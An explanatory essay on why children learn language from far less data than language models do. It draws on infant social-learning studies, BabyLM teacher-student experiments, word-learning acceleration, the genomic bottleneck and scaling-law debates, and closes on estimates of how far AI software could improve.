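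Another 32 infants received the same sessions through recordings of the same speakers, half on video and half with sound only. The 28 who finished did no better than the English group, although they had heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, compared with about 33,000 for the live group.

This experiment doesn't isolate responsiveness, because a live speaker is also physically present and easier to attend to. On a five-point scale of attention, infants averaged 3.5 with the live Mandarin speaker, 2.8 with the video and 1.5 with the sound alone. Attention can't be the whole explanation, though, because infants who watched the video attended more than those who only listened, but didn't learn more.

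Kuhl later proposed, in *Is speech learning 'gated' by social brain*, that social interaction acts as a gate that determines which sounds infants learn from. Kuhl and colleagues had pointed to a similar effect in white-crowned sparrows, which reject another species' song on tape but learn it from a live bird. However, young birds do learn their own species' song from a recording when they press a key to play it, so for some birds control over the sound may substitute for social interaction.

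Infants can also learn some things without a partner. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites a study in which 8- to 10-month-olds regained sensitivity to faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. In another study it cites, 12-month-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD that their parents played at home without drawing attention to it.

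### Video chat

Video chat separates responsiveness from physical presence. Roseberry (2011) used it in *Blicking through video chats*, a study she later published with Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff. They taught four made-up verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the procedure. An experimenter performed an action, such as turning a toy in an unusual way, while saying "I'm meeping this toy." Some children saw this in person and some over video chat, after a warm-up in which the experimenter played with them and used their names. The rest watched a recording of the experimenter's video chat with another child, as a yoked control.

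In the test, children saw two actions side by side and heard "Where is meeping?" Children taught over video chat did as well as those taught in person and far better than those who had watched the recording. Among the children with a responsive partner, those who looked more at the partner's eyes learned more. But a recording of someone else's conversation teaches especially poorly because the speaker uses the wrong name and reacts to things the viewer didn't do.

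*Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem with a larger experiment on 176 toddlers, 22 in each combination of two ages, two formats (in person or on video) and two styles of speaker (responsive or scripted). The responsive speaker used the child's name and waited if the child became distracted. The scripted speaker smiled at set times and carried on regardless. In every condition, the speaker put one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a clear bin, looked into the bucket and said, "Here's a modi!" To learn the word, the child had to work out that it meant the hidden object. An experimenter then held out both objects and asked for the modi, four times.

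| Speaker | 24 months: correct choices out of 4 | 30 months: correct choices out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, scripted | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| Video chat, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Recorded video, scripted | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Guessing would give an average of 2 correct choices. Both age groups did reliably better than that with a responsive speaker in the room, and the older group also did so with a scripted speaker in the room. Neither group reliably learned the word from video, even when the speaker was responsive. Responsiveness had no significant effect overall at either age. Among the younger children with a speaker in the room, those with the responsive speaker averaged 0.69 more correct choices than those with the scripted one, but with 22 children per group the difference could be due to chance.

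Troseth and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from Roseberry's. The children in Roseberry's study had a warm-up, heard each verb 12 times and took the test on a screen. The children in Troseth's study had no warm-up over video, heard the word only a few times and had to apply it to real objects.

An earlier experiment also suggests that the warm-up matters. Two-year-olds followed spoken directions for finding a hidden object about three times as often when the speaker was in the room as when the same person was on television. After five minutes of games and conversation with the person over live video, they followed the directions about as well as when the speaker was in the room. Toddlers may ignore a person on a screen until they learn that the person can respond to them.

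The benefit of a responsive partner also depends on age. Zero to Three's *Virtual family time* describes a study in which children spent a week either video chatting with a researcher or watching recordings of the same activities. Those aged 12 to 16 months learned from neither. By preschool age, real responsiveness may no longer be necessary. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* reports equal gains from a real conversation and from a recording that imitates one.

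### Replies to babbling

The evidence for contingency is clearer when infants are learning to make sounds themselves. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade asked mothers of infants aged nine and a half months to say particular sounds. For some infants the sounds came right after they babbled, and for others the timing was unrelated to their babbling. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, some mothers said clear, resonant vowels and others said words that alternated consonants and vowels.

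Infants who received timely replies to their babbling changed it to match what they heard. Those who heard vowels produced more resonant vowels, and those who heard words produced more syllables with a consonant and a vowel. Infants who heard the same kinds of sounds at times unrelated to their babbling did not change it in this way. Since the changes depended on the type of reply, the replies did more than encourage the infants to babble.

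A timely reply may help because the infant can compare it with a sound they have just made. Similarly, someone learning to throw darts blindfolded learns more if a friend says where each dart landed right after the throw than if the friend reads out the same list later in random order. The experiment measured only infants' babbling in the laboratory, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted or whether it helped them learn words sooner.

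### Do infants know when someone is teaching them?

In their theory of natural pedagogy, Gergely Csibra and György Gergely propose that people evolved both to teach and to learn from teachers. They argue that infants treat eye contact, infant-directed speech and contingent responses as signals that someone is about to show them something worth learning. *How relevant is social interaction in second language learning?* cites them for the idea that adults use signals such as eye gaze to guide children to the information they should learn.

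Csibra and Gergely also argue that infants expect such lessons to be general. A child who watches someone drink from a cup might conclude only that this person is drinking from this cup, but one who takes it as a lesson can conclude that cups are for drinking. If infants assume this, one demonstration could replace the several examples they would otherwise need to find out whether a fact applies to all cups.

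A 2008 experiment by Atsushi Senju and Csibra supports the theory. Six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if the adult had first looked at them or spoken to them in an infant-directed voice. But in 2014 Joanna Szufnarowska and colleagues found that infants of the same age also followed the gaze of an adult who had first looked down and shivered. Shivering attracts attention without communicating anything, so eye contact may have worked in the earlier study only because it caught the infants' attention. In 2016 Cecilia Heyes argued more broadly that attention and ordinary learning can explain infants' responses to such signals.

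In a 2008 experiment by Jennifer Yoon, Mark Johnson and Csibra, an adult either addressed nine-month-olds and pointed at an object, or merely reached for it. After the pointing, the infants tended to notice if a different object later appeared in its place. After the reaching, they tended to notice if the object had moved. Attention alone doesn't explain this difference. An object's appearance is usually a better guide to its kind than its location is, so the result fits the idea that infants expect general lessons, but it is far from showing that one demonstration teaches them a general rule.

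### Teaching can reduce exploration

If children assume that a teacher has chosen what to show them, they can also draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz et al., 2011) tested this with preschool children, who saw an adult make a new toy squeak but did not see the several other things it could do. For some children, the adult presented the squeak as a lesson on how the toy worked. For others, the adult seemed to discover it by accident, or began a lesson and then broke off.

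Children who received the full lesson learned about the squeak straight away but then played almost only with that part of the toy. The other groups explored more widely and found more of its functions. Children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching one adult teach another.

This narrowing is what a good reasoner would do. Suppose a child initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy does something besides squeak. The next table uses made-up numbers to show how that belief should change.

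| What the child saw | Chance of seeing this if the toy only squeaks | Chance of seeing this if it does one more thing | Updated chance that it does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult sets off the squeak by accident | The same | The same | 50% |
| A teacher demonstrates the squeak, then has to leave | 100% | 50%, because the teacher might have started with the other function | 33% |
| A teacher demonstrates the squeak and finishes the lesson | 100% | 10%, because a good teacher would usually show both | 9% |

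The last figure comes from Bayes' theorem: 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09. A child who starts with the same curiosity in each case therefore has much less reason to explore after a full lesson. The same reasoning let the learner in the keyboard example conclude from a single working key that all the keys worked. This reasoning saves a lot of searching when the teacher is thorough, but it misled these children because the adult had deliberately left things out.

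### Learning a game from play and advice

Adults face the same trade-off. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) recruited 120 people to play unfamiliar video games made of coloured squares. Players had to discover the rules as they went and had 15 lives to complete four levels. Forty people learned only by playing, 40 could also read advice from an earlier human player, and 40 could also read advice from a computer program that had played the game.

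Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25. In four of the games, warnings about dangers cut deaths by 37% to 67%. Advice helped least in games that depended on quick reactions, because players could improve at those only through practice.

About 11% of the messages contained an error. In one game, a player who had read that the harmless green squares were dangerous never touched them in the first three rounds, while other players touched them five times on average. That player could discover the mistake only by touching the squares.

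Colas and colleagues also built the program to learn from both play and advice. It treats each possible set of rules as a theory, T, and judges it by its fit with its own experience of the game, E, and the advice it received, L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The prior P(T) favours theories with fewer rules. The program estimates P(E | T) by replaying its own moves in a simulation of the game under theory T and counting how often the same things happen. It uses Meta's Llama 3.1 language model to estimate P(L | T), the probability that a player who believed T would write that advice.

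For example, suppose the advice is "avoid yellow at all cost!" and a player who thinks yellow squares kill is 20 times as likely to write it as one who thinks they are harmless. If the program initially gave the two theories equal probability, reading the advice raises the probability that yellow kills to 20/21, or about 95%, without the program having to lose a life.

The program needed a median of 2.5 attempts without advice and 1.25 with human advice. A standard trial-and-error learning program completed no levels in ten lives. Most of the difference between the two programs comes from the first program's prior. It considers only rules that it can write in the language the games were written in, and it can interpret advice only because Llama has learned English.

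In another experiment, ten copies of the program played one after another, each with two lives, and each left advice for the next. Later players did better than the first in eight of the ten games, and in the other two the first player already did very well. But in one game with two good strategies, the advice could describe only one, which sometimes steered later players away from the other. Teaching can therefore help knowledge build up over generations, but it can also reduce the range of strategies each generation tries.

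### Teachers for small language models

In 2025, the BabyLM Challenge added a track in which a small "student" model could learn from a larger "teacher" model. The student could receive at most 100 million words, including anything the teacher wrote, and could write at most 100 million of its own. The teacher could correct or score the student's writing, or write new text in response to it. The student had no access to the teacher's internal settings or the probabilities the teacher gave to each word.

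The organisers also built a baseline for entrants to beat. The student model continued a passage, Llama 3.1 rewrote the continuation to improve its grammar and coherence, and the student learned to prefer the rewritten version to its own.

Four teams entered ten models. The winner's average score was 37.6, compared with 37.3 for the organisers' example and 43.5 for the organisers' best model without a teacher. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as training on text, but the model that scored 43.5 used GPT-BERT, a better network design than the winner's older GPT-2. A GPT-2 model trained on text alone scored 36.2. The winner predicted human behaviour such as reading times better than that model (20.8 vs. 17.1) but did slightly worse on language tasks (54.4 vs. 55.4). On this evidence, a teacher made little difference to general language skill.

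*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) was the winning entry. The researchers trained the student on ordinary text, then gave it the same fairy-tale opening 331,200 times, and each time it wrote a short continuation. Llama 3.1 scored each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The researchers used these scores, plus a small bonus for longer stories, to train the student to write higher-scoring stories.

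After this feedback, a student that had read 90 million words told better stories, by the teacher's scores, than one that had read 500 million words without feedback. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that a million words of feedback were equivalent to 410 million words of ordinary text. The million "words" seem to be the scores, since three scores for each of 331,200 stories come to about 994,000. A score with four possible values carries at most two bits, so the teacher provided very little information, but all of it was about the student's own writing.

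The comparison covers only one task. The student practised with a single story opening, and the teacher that trained it also scored the final stories. On the other tests, the clearest gain was in tracking objects as they move, where the student with the most reading improved from 30.3% to 33.1%. Grammar scores barely changed.

Feedback also worked only if the student had already read enough. A student that had read 20 million words before the feedback learned to write longer stories but not better ones. Students that had read 90 million or 200 million words gained the most. A teacher can score only what the student produces, so it has nothing to reward when the student can't yet write a coherent sentence.

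Mayer Martins and colleagues also report that the feedback took 20 hours on a graphics processor, while training on 900 million words took less than ten. At that rate, the 410 million words that the feedback replaced would have taken less than five hours, so the feedback saved data but used more than four times as much computing time. Most of the extra time went on having the student write 20 million words of stories, rather than on having the teacher mark them.

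Charpentier and colleagues also describe ContingentChat, which trains small models to give relevant replies in conversation with a teacher model. The training made the models' replies more grammatical and coherent. This is closer to how a parent talks with a child, but ContingentChat tests whether models can learn to respond well, so it doesn't show whether conversation reduces the amount of text they need to learn a language.

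### Who pays for the teacher's knowledge?

The BabyLM Challenge counts the words a student model receives but not the words its teacher was trained on. Llama 3 was trained on about 12 trillion words, 120,000 times the student's limit. A model that learns from a million of Llama's scores is using some of what Llama learned from those words.

Whether to charge the student for them depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how little data is enough to produce a skilled model from nothing should count them all. Someone who already has a good teacher and wants to train another model cheaply can ignore them, because nobody has to pay that cost again. Between these extremes, the cost can be shared among students:

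data per student = the student's own words + the teacher's words ÷ the number of students

If Llama taught a million students, each student's share of its training text would be 12 million words, about what a child in a talkative home hears in a year. But the students would mostly learn the same things, so together they wouldn't know a million times as much as one student.

People can also learn from experience that others gathered. In Colas and colleagues' chain, the tenth player used two lives but benefited from the 18 that earlier players had used. Similarly, a child can learn from one sentence that a certain mushroom is poisonous, which other people learned by getting sick.

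Counting the words that a child's teachers have heard and read doesn't close the data gap between children and language models. Frank's highest estimate for a 20-year-old who reads a lot is 400 million words heard or read. Three such adults would have a combined total of 1.2 billion words, a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's corpus. Even 200 of them would have only 80 billion, less than a quarter of GPT-3's corpus.

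Adults learn much of what they know from other people and could not have discovered it alone, however long they tried. A medical student may learn a drug's safe dose in an afternoon, but finding that dose took experiments on thousands of patients.

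## Is the human learner better, as well as its data?

Responsive adults and well-chosen examples reduce the amount of data a child needs, but models trained on the words children hear still learn much less from those words than children do. Children may therefore also be better learners. To measure how much the learner and the data each contribute, researchers would have to test children and models on each other's data as well as their own.

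| | A child's experience | Text from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Human learner | Every child is an example: fluent by about five after hearing at most 60 million words or so | Nobody can test this in full: reading 12 trillion words at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 91,000 years |
| Machine learner | Researchers have tested part of this: they have trained models on transcripts and head-camera video, but not on touch, movement or replies to the model's own mistakes | Every large language model is an example: fluent after hundreds of billions of words or more, though it may not need so many |

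The data gap is between a child and a large language model, which differ both as learners and in the data they receive. Controlled-rearing experiments hold the learner fixed and vary the data, but only with machines. Even in the most favourable result, a word of speech to children was worth about ten words of ordinary text. People sometimes learn from text alone, as when a student reads about ancient Rome, but only after a childhood of other experience.

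### Why the two effects don't simply add up

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a machine needs 10 billion words of internet text to reach some skill, or 2.5 billion words of the kind a child gets. Suppose a person needs 100 million words of internet text, or 10 million of the kind a child gets. The machine trained on internet text then needs 1,000 times as many words as the person learning from a child's data. If we change the data first, the words needed fall by a factor of 4, and changing the learner reduces them by a further factor of 250. If we change the learner first, they fall by a factor of 100, and changing the data reduces them by a further factor of 10. Both calculations are correct, so the data's share of the gap depends on which we change first.

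Learners also produce some of their own data, so a better learner ends up with better data. A toddler who remembers a name after hearing it twice can pick up another toy and hear its name while a slower learner is still busy with the first toy.

Good data can improve the learner, because what a child learns at one age changes how the child learns later. Recent work on vocabulary suggests that this change could be large.

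### Word learning that speeds up

In accumulator models of word learning, a child gains some evidence about a word each time they hear it, and learns the word when the total reaches a threshold. Frank tested whether the amount gained per hearing stays the same as children grow.

The data came from checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. Frank used the records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese, each with at least three checklists from different ages. The model gives the odds that a child says a word, meaning the probability that the child says it divided by the probability that the child doesn't:

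ln(odds) = ξ + κ ln(t/18) + ln(H) − δ

Here t is the child's age in months, ξ is how efficiently the child learns, H is the number of waking hours in a month, and δ is how hard the word is. The odds grow in proportion to t^κ, so the exponent κ (kappa) sets how quickly they rise with age.

If κ is 1, the odds that a child says a word grow in proportion to the time the child has spent listening, so each hour adds the same amount. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months and has listened for a third longer by 24 months. If κ is 1, the odds are then a third higher and the chance is 13%. If κ is 12, the odds are about 32 times higher and the chance is 78%.

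Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets, and the model estimated that κ was above 1 for 99.5% of children. Frank also predicted the latest checklist from the earlier ones for 371 Norwegian children with at least six checklists. Given five earlier checklists, a model that included acceleration made better predictions for 92% of the children than one with κ fixed at 1. The data were too sparse to estimate reliably how much acceleration differs between children.

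Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly they got better at predicting each word as training data increased. The typical κ was about 1.2. It was also near 1 in a set of models trained on progressively larger amounts of text, and in an earlier study of GPT-2 and three other designs, all trained on books and Wikipedia. Each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the error that more data could still remove, whereas children learned more from each new stretch of experience than from the one before.

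### How far to trust the exponent

Taken literally, a κ of 12 would mean that hearing a word at age three is worth about 2,000 times as much as hearing it at 18 months (2¹¹ = 2,048). That would account for a large part of the data gap. But the estimate depends on the model's assumption that the odds of saying a word grow smoothly with experience.

Suppose instead that a child says a word after hearing 50 equally useful examples, which arrive at random times but at a steady average rate. The age at which the fiftieth arrives varies by about 14% either way, so the chance that the child says the word rises from near zero to near certainty over a fairly narrow range of ages. Fitting Frank's formula to that rise gives a κ of about 11, even though every example counted equally. A high κ is therefore not enough to show that each example counts for more as children get older.

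This also affects the comparison with language models. Parents report whether a child says a word or not, while a model's predictions improve gradually, so any threshold in the child will make learning look more sudden. To check whether the formulas were responsible for the difference, Frank fitted the language model formula to the children's data. The children's κ was still between 6.3 and 10.2, even before a correction that raised most of the estimates. However, using the same formula still compares parents' yes-or-no reports with gradual improvements in a model's predictions.

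The number of times children have heard each word is better evidence of acceleration. Frank estimated this from transcripts and found that, among words of the same type, children had heard later-learned words fewer times by the time they said them. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank's model with κ fixed at 1 spread the learning of the checklist words from 5 months of age to 21 years. However, the checklists contain words that toddlers commonly say, so they probably omit rare words that take thousands of examples to learn, which would exaggerate the pattern.

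Parents' reports reflect how talkative a child is as well as how many words the child knows. Frank compared statistical models without changing anything in the children's lives, so the study can't show what causes the acceleration.

### What could make later words easier

Maturation is one possible explanation. Over the first three years, children's memory improves and they get faster at processing speech, so they can get more out of each sentence. A language model's design stays the same throughout training.

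Another candidate is learning to learn, in which children use what they already know to learn more. A child who knows "cup" and hears "Pass the whisk" while looking at a cup and a whisk can work out which one is the whisk, while a child who knows neither word needs more evidence. But in a 2009 analysis that Frank cites, Mitchell and McMurray added this kind of help to an accumulator model and found that it changed the timing of vocabulary growth but could not by itself produce acceleration that wasn't already due to the mix of easy and hard words.

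Children might also receive better input as they grow. The amount doesn't seem to change much, since Frank found no significant change with age in the number of words children heard per hour in four sets of recordings. Frank also doubts that the order of the input explains the acceleration, because ordering text by age or simplicity hasn't helped language models. Richer conversation is still a possible cause, since older children can ask questions and parents can explain more.

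Machines can also learn to learn, but the training usually takes a lot of data. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) describes networks trained on many related tasks until they can learn a new one from a few examples. They are sample-efficient only within that family of tasks.

Less practice may be enough. In a 2025 study that Frank cites, Tal Linzen, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a model on as much child-directed speech as a child might hear. They repeatedly gave it a few sentences containing a placeholder for a word and had it produce another sentence using the same word. The model became about as good at learning new words from a few examples as a language model trained on orders of magnitude more text. The gain came from changing how the model learned from the speech, though the gain was limited to this one skill.

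### Learning to look at shape

Psychologists have also changed how children learn. Objects called "cup" vary in colour and material but have similar shapes. By about age two, children tend to apply a new object name to other objects of the same shape, a habit called the shape bias. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tested whether teaching children this habit early would speed up their learning.

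Researchers taught eight 17-month-olds four made-up names, such as "zup" and "dax", in weekly play sessions of about 20 minutes. The sessions ran for seven weeks, a little over two hours in total. Each name went with two objects that had the same shape but differed in colour, size and material. Eight other children had no lessons.

The researchers then held up an unfamiliar object, gave it a new name, and asked the child to find another one. The child could choose an object with the same shape, colour or texture, so guessing would pick the same shape 33% of the time. The children who had lessons chose the same shape 70% of the time, and the others 34%.

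The lessons also seemed to help children learn object names at home. According to parents' checklists, the children who had lessons started with about 16 object names and gained 41 over eight weeks, while the others started with about 18 and gained 14. The two groups learned other kinds of words at similar rates, as we'd expect if the lessons had taught only what object names tend to mean.

Parents who watched the lessons might have copied them at home, so Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment with 24 children. One group had the same lessons as before. Another learned names for objects that matched in colour or texture instead of shape. A third played with the same-shaped objects but heard no names. Only the first group later applied new names by shape, and it learned object names faster than the other two. Parents in the colour-and-texture group heard just as much naming, so copying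 the lessons doesn't explain the result.

If both groups in the first experiment heard similar speech at home, the lessons roughly tripled the number of object names children learned from that speech, though this estimate comes from two groups of eight. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2002 study, acknowledge in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* that the earliest studies of the shape bias were too small by today's standards. They cite two other studies in which training increased children's vocabulary, and report that the bias depends more on how many words a child says than on the child's age.

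Kucker and colleagues also show that children adjust the habit to their language. When an object has cues that suggest an animal, two-year-olds learning English generalise its name by shape alone, while those learning Japanese consider both shape and texture. A fixed rule supplied by evolution would be less likely to vary in this way.

### Learning from one example or three

Children also need to know how broadly a name applies. If an adult points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. In 2007 Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that learners consider, for each possible meaning, how likely they would be to see the examples they were given. An example that fits both a narrow and a broad meaning is more likely if the narrow one is correct, so each such example counts in its favour.

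For example, suppose one dog in ten is a Dalmatian, and the child starts out believing that "fep" is ten times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". One Dalmatian is ten times as likely to turn up as an example if the word means "Dalmatian", so the two meanings become equally probable. After three Dalmatians in a row, "Dalmatian" is 100 times as probable as "dog":

(10/1) × (1/10)³ = 1/100

Xu and Tenenbaum found that preschool children and adults tended to extend a new word to other dogs after seeing it applied to one Dalmatian, but much less after seeing it applied to three. John Spencer and colleagues reported in 2011 that the effect depended on showing the three examples together. Molly Lewis and Frank later found the effect whether or not the examples were shown together, and traced the disagreement to the order of the questions.

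This method of learning requires sensible candidate meanings, such as "dog", and the assumption that the examples are representative. It does not require an unusual algorithm. The child starts with both the candidate meanings and the assumption, and a learner without them would need more examples.

### Video games without familiar cues

Adults bring much more prior knowledge to a new task. Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this in 2018 by removing familiar cues from a simple video game. Samuel Knoche uses their results in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) to argue that most of the apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons.

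People playing a video game normally assume that ladders are for climbing, spikes are dangerous and keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces a player could use, or made similar things look different. Each change slowed people down. Hiding the main visual cues about objects all at once increased the time people took to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20, and made their exploration close to random. A curiosity-driven artificial agent hardly slowed down when most of these cues were removed from a smaller game, because it had never relied on them.

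Familiar cues therefore made people at least ten times faster in this game. Their earlier experience probably helped even more than this, because players without these cues still understood space, movement, and cause and effect. But this doesn't show that people and machines would learn equally fast from the same starting point.

Some programs now learn games quickly without this knowledge. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN trained on 924 hours of play per game. Knoche reports that EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, trained on about two hours of play for each game in a set of Atari games. Its median score was 1.29 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. The two programs differ in other ways, but a better algorithm evidently reduced the play needed by a factor of hundreds.

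EfficientZero V2 learns to predict what will happen in the game, plans with those predictions and replays past experience, so it does more computation per minute of play. It still does badly in games that need long plans and rarely give rewards. A person who sees a locked door in such a game might look for a key, whereas the program has to discover by trial and error that keys matter.

### What fits in a genome

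A newborn has no experience of keys, but evolution may have given it other useful assumptions. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, and that animals are born with highly structured brain wiring that lets them learn very quickly.

The genome can't list that wiring connection by connection. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The human brain has at least 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genome has less than one bit for every 16,000 of them. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome instead has to encode compact rules for building a brain, such as which types of cell should connect.

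Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea in artificial networks by compressing their connections into a much smaller set of instructions. They compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the rebuilt networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further learning. This shows that a small "genome" can carry useful abilities, at least for the modest tasks in the study.

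In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the same limit to argue against the claim that evolution did the equivalent of a language model's training. Patel notes that a large model's parameters fill terabytes, thousands of times the size of a genome. Patel suggests that evolution instead found good learning procedures and goals, and that each person still learns the details in one lifetime.

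A goal can be compact and still save a lot of data. Knoche gives the example of Agent57, a game-playing program whose designers rewarded it for finding new situations as well as for scoring points. It beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a common test, including games in which ordinary rewards are so rare that earlier programs learned almost nothing. Inherited curiosity could similarly help infants look for experiences they can learn from.

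The genome is also large enough to hold some knowledge. A person's knowledge of their native language, estimated at 1.5 megabytes, would fit in it hundreds of times over. But children learn whichever language they hear, so evolution can't have supplied the words, though it could have supplied assumptions about words or grammar that hold in every language.

### Would a larger model need as little data?

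The brain is also much larger than current models, if we count each connection as one of a model's adjustable settings, or parameters. According to Knoche, the brain has about 150 trillion connections, roughly 15 times the rumoured size of one of the largest models. Larger models need less data to reach a given level of error, so size alone might make people more sample-efficient.

Patel argues that it can't explain much, using a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 and that the field calls the Chinchilla scaling law:

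error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants, and DeepMind's estimates of the exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When developers divide a fixed amount of calculation between size and data in the best way, the term for size is β/α, or 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no error from size, so it could have 1.82 times as much error from lack of data and still do equally well. It would need less data by a factor of:

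1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

That is less than one order of magnitude, out of a gap of three to six.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern rejects this calculation and proposes, in *Scaling hypothesis 2: are humans just more over-parameterized?*, that size does explain much of human efficiency. DeepMind's researchers measured models of one network type, trained with fairly standard settings to use computing power efficiently. Gwern points out that other researchers have made models about ten times more sample-efficient by training on the same text several times, combining models, or penalising large parameter values more strongly. The formula may therefore not apply to a model designed to learn from little data. Nobody has tested this by training a brain-sized network on the amount of text a child encounters.

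### Skills too new for evolution

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever argued that people learn better than machines and that inherited knowledge can't explain why. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may have equipped people well for seeing, hearing and moving, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. This could explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever recalls recognising cars well enough for driving by age five, despite having spent most of the time at home and seen little variety.

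Mathematics and computer programming are much more recent, so evolution has had little time to prepare people for them. Sutskever argues that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, this suggests that people have "just better machine learning, period". Patel pointed out that models already outperform the average person in both subjects, but this doesn't affect the argument, which is about how people learn.

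People can use old abilities to learn a new subject, however. A programmer uses language, plans a sequence of steps and keeps track of where things are, and these abilities are much older than computers. People also designed programming languages and mathematical notation for human minds, and dropped versions that were too hard to use. These subjects may therefore suit human minds partly because people shaped them that way.

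The argument counts against people inheriting detailed knowledge of algebra, but not against their inheriting a general expectation that the world consists of objects, causes and reusable rules. Such an expectation could be compact enough to inherit and would help with almost any subject. A good general prior like this may differ little from a better learning algorithm.

### Experience, teachers and practice

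People who learn mathematics or programming have also had years of preparation. An hour of mathematics a day, 180 days a year, for 12 years gives a student more than 2,000 hours of teaching, with selected examples and corrections to the student's own mistakes. Learning to program a few years later looks quick only if we leave out this time. Knoche makes the same point about driving, which people learn after nearly two decades of learning other things.

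Language models can learn quickly once they have had preparation comparable to a person's. Knoche notes that a large model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or unfamiliar software after reading its documentation once. Here a trained model resembles an educated adult, and the difference in sample efficiency is much smaller.

This reply explains why adults learn new skills quickly, but not how they prepared on so little data. Even a heavy reader has read or heard only a few hundred million words by age twenty, including those in every mathematics lesson.

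Driving shows a similar remainder. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. By Knoche's figures, Tesla's cars have driven 10 billion miles with supervised self-driving software, and Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver. At 30 miles an hour, those distances would take about 3,700 and 74 times as long as the teenager has been awake. The companies may not have trained on all of these miles, and both also train on simulated driving, which the totals leave out. Knoche adds that a Tesla's software has to fit into 16 gigabytes of memory, so it is far smaller than a brain and may need more data as a result.

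Patel objects that models should have caught up with an educated adult after their general training, but they still need a lot of data to learn each new skill. AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples of a single kind of work, such as formatting documents. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each training problem.

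Part of this may reflect what companies choose to pay for. Patel accepts that heavy training makes commercial sense because a company can spread the cost over billions of uses of one model. Such a company will keep adding examples as long as they improve the product, so the total doesn't show how few would have been enough. But this incentive is a weaker explanation for the number of attempts per problem, since a learner that got as much from each attempt as a student does would gain less from the rest.

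The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more direct objection in a reply to Knoche. He argues that if current algorithms learned as people do, engineers could give one the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience from videos, books and virtual worlds, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. This would be far easier than what self-driving companies have done, he argues, so someone would already have done it if it were possible.

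Knoche agrees that some algorithms are still missing but thinks model size is also a large part of the problem. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few standard additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is at most about 17,500 hours of driving, a fifth of the time a 16-year-old has spent awake.

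## What does this imply for how far AI software can improve?

AI companies can make better models by using more chips or by improving their software, which covers learning algorithms, training data and the methods for using a trained model. The software ceiling is the most that better software could raise AI capability on fixed hardware. Nobody can calculate it from theory, so forecasters use the human learner as a benchmark. A person can become an expert in about 30 years with a brain that uses about 20 watts, so a learner this efficient is physically possible, and engineers might find a way to match it.

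The human benchmark gives only a lower limit on how far AI software can improve, since machines might learn more efficiently than people do. It matters most to researchers who expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, become better at research as a result, and then improve the software again. This could happen without new chips, but progress would slow as the software neared its ceiling.

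### From a hypothetical AI researcher to the ceiling

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the limit on AI software improvement in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They measure learning in FLOP (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) and take a human lifetime's learning to be 10²⁴ FLOP.

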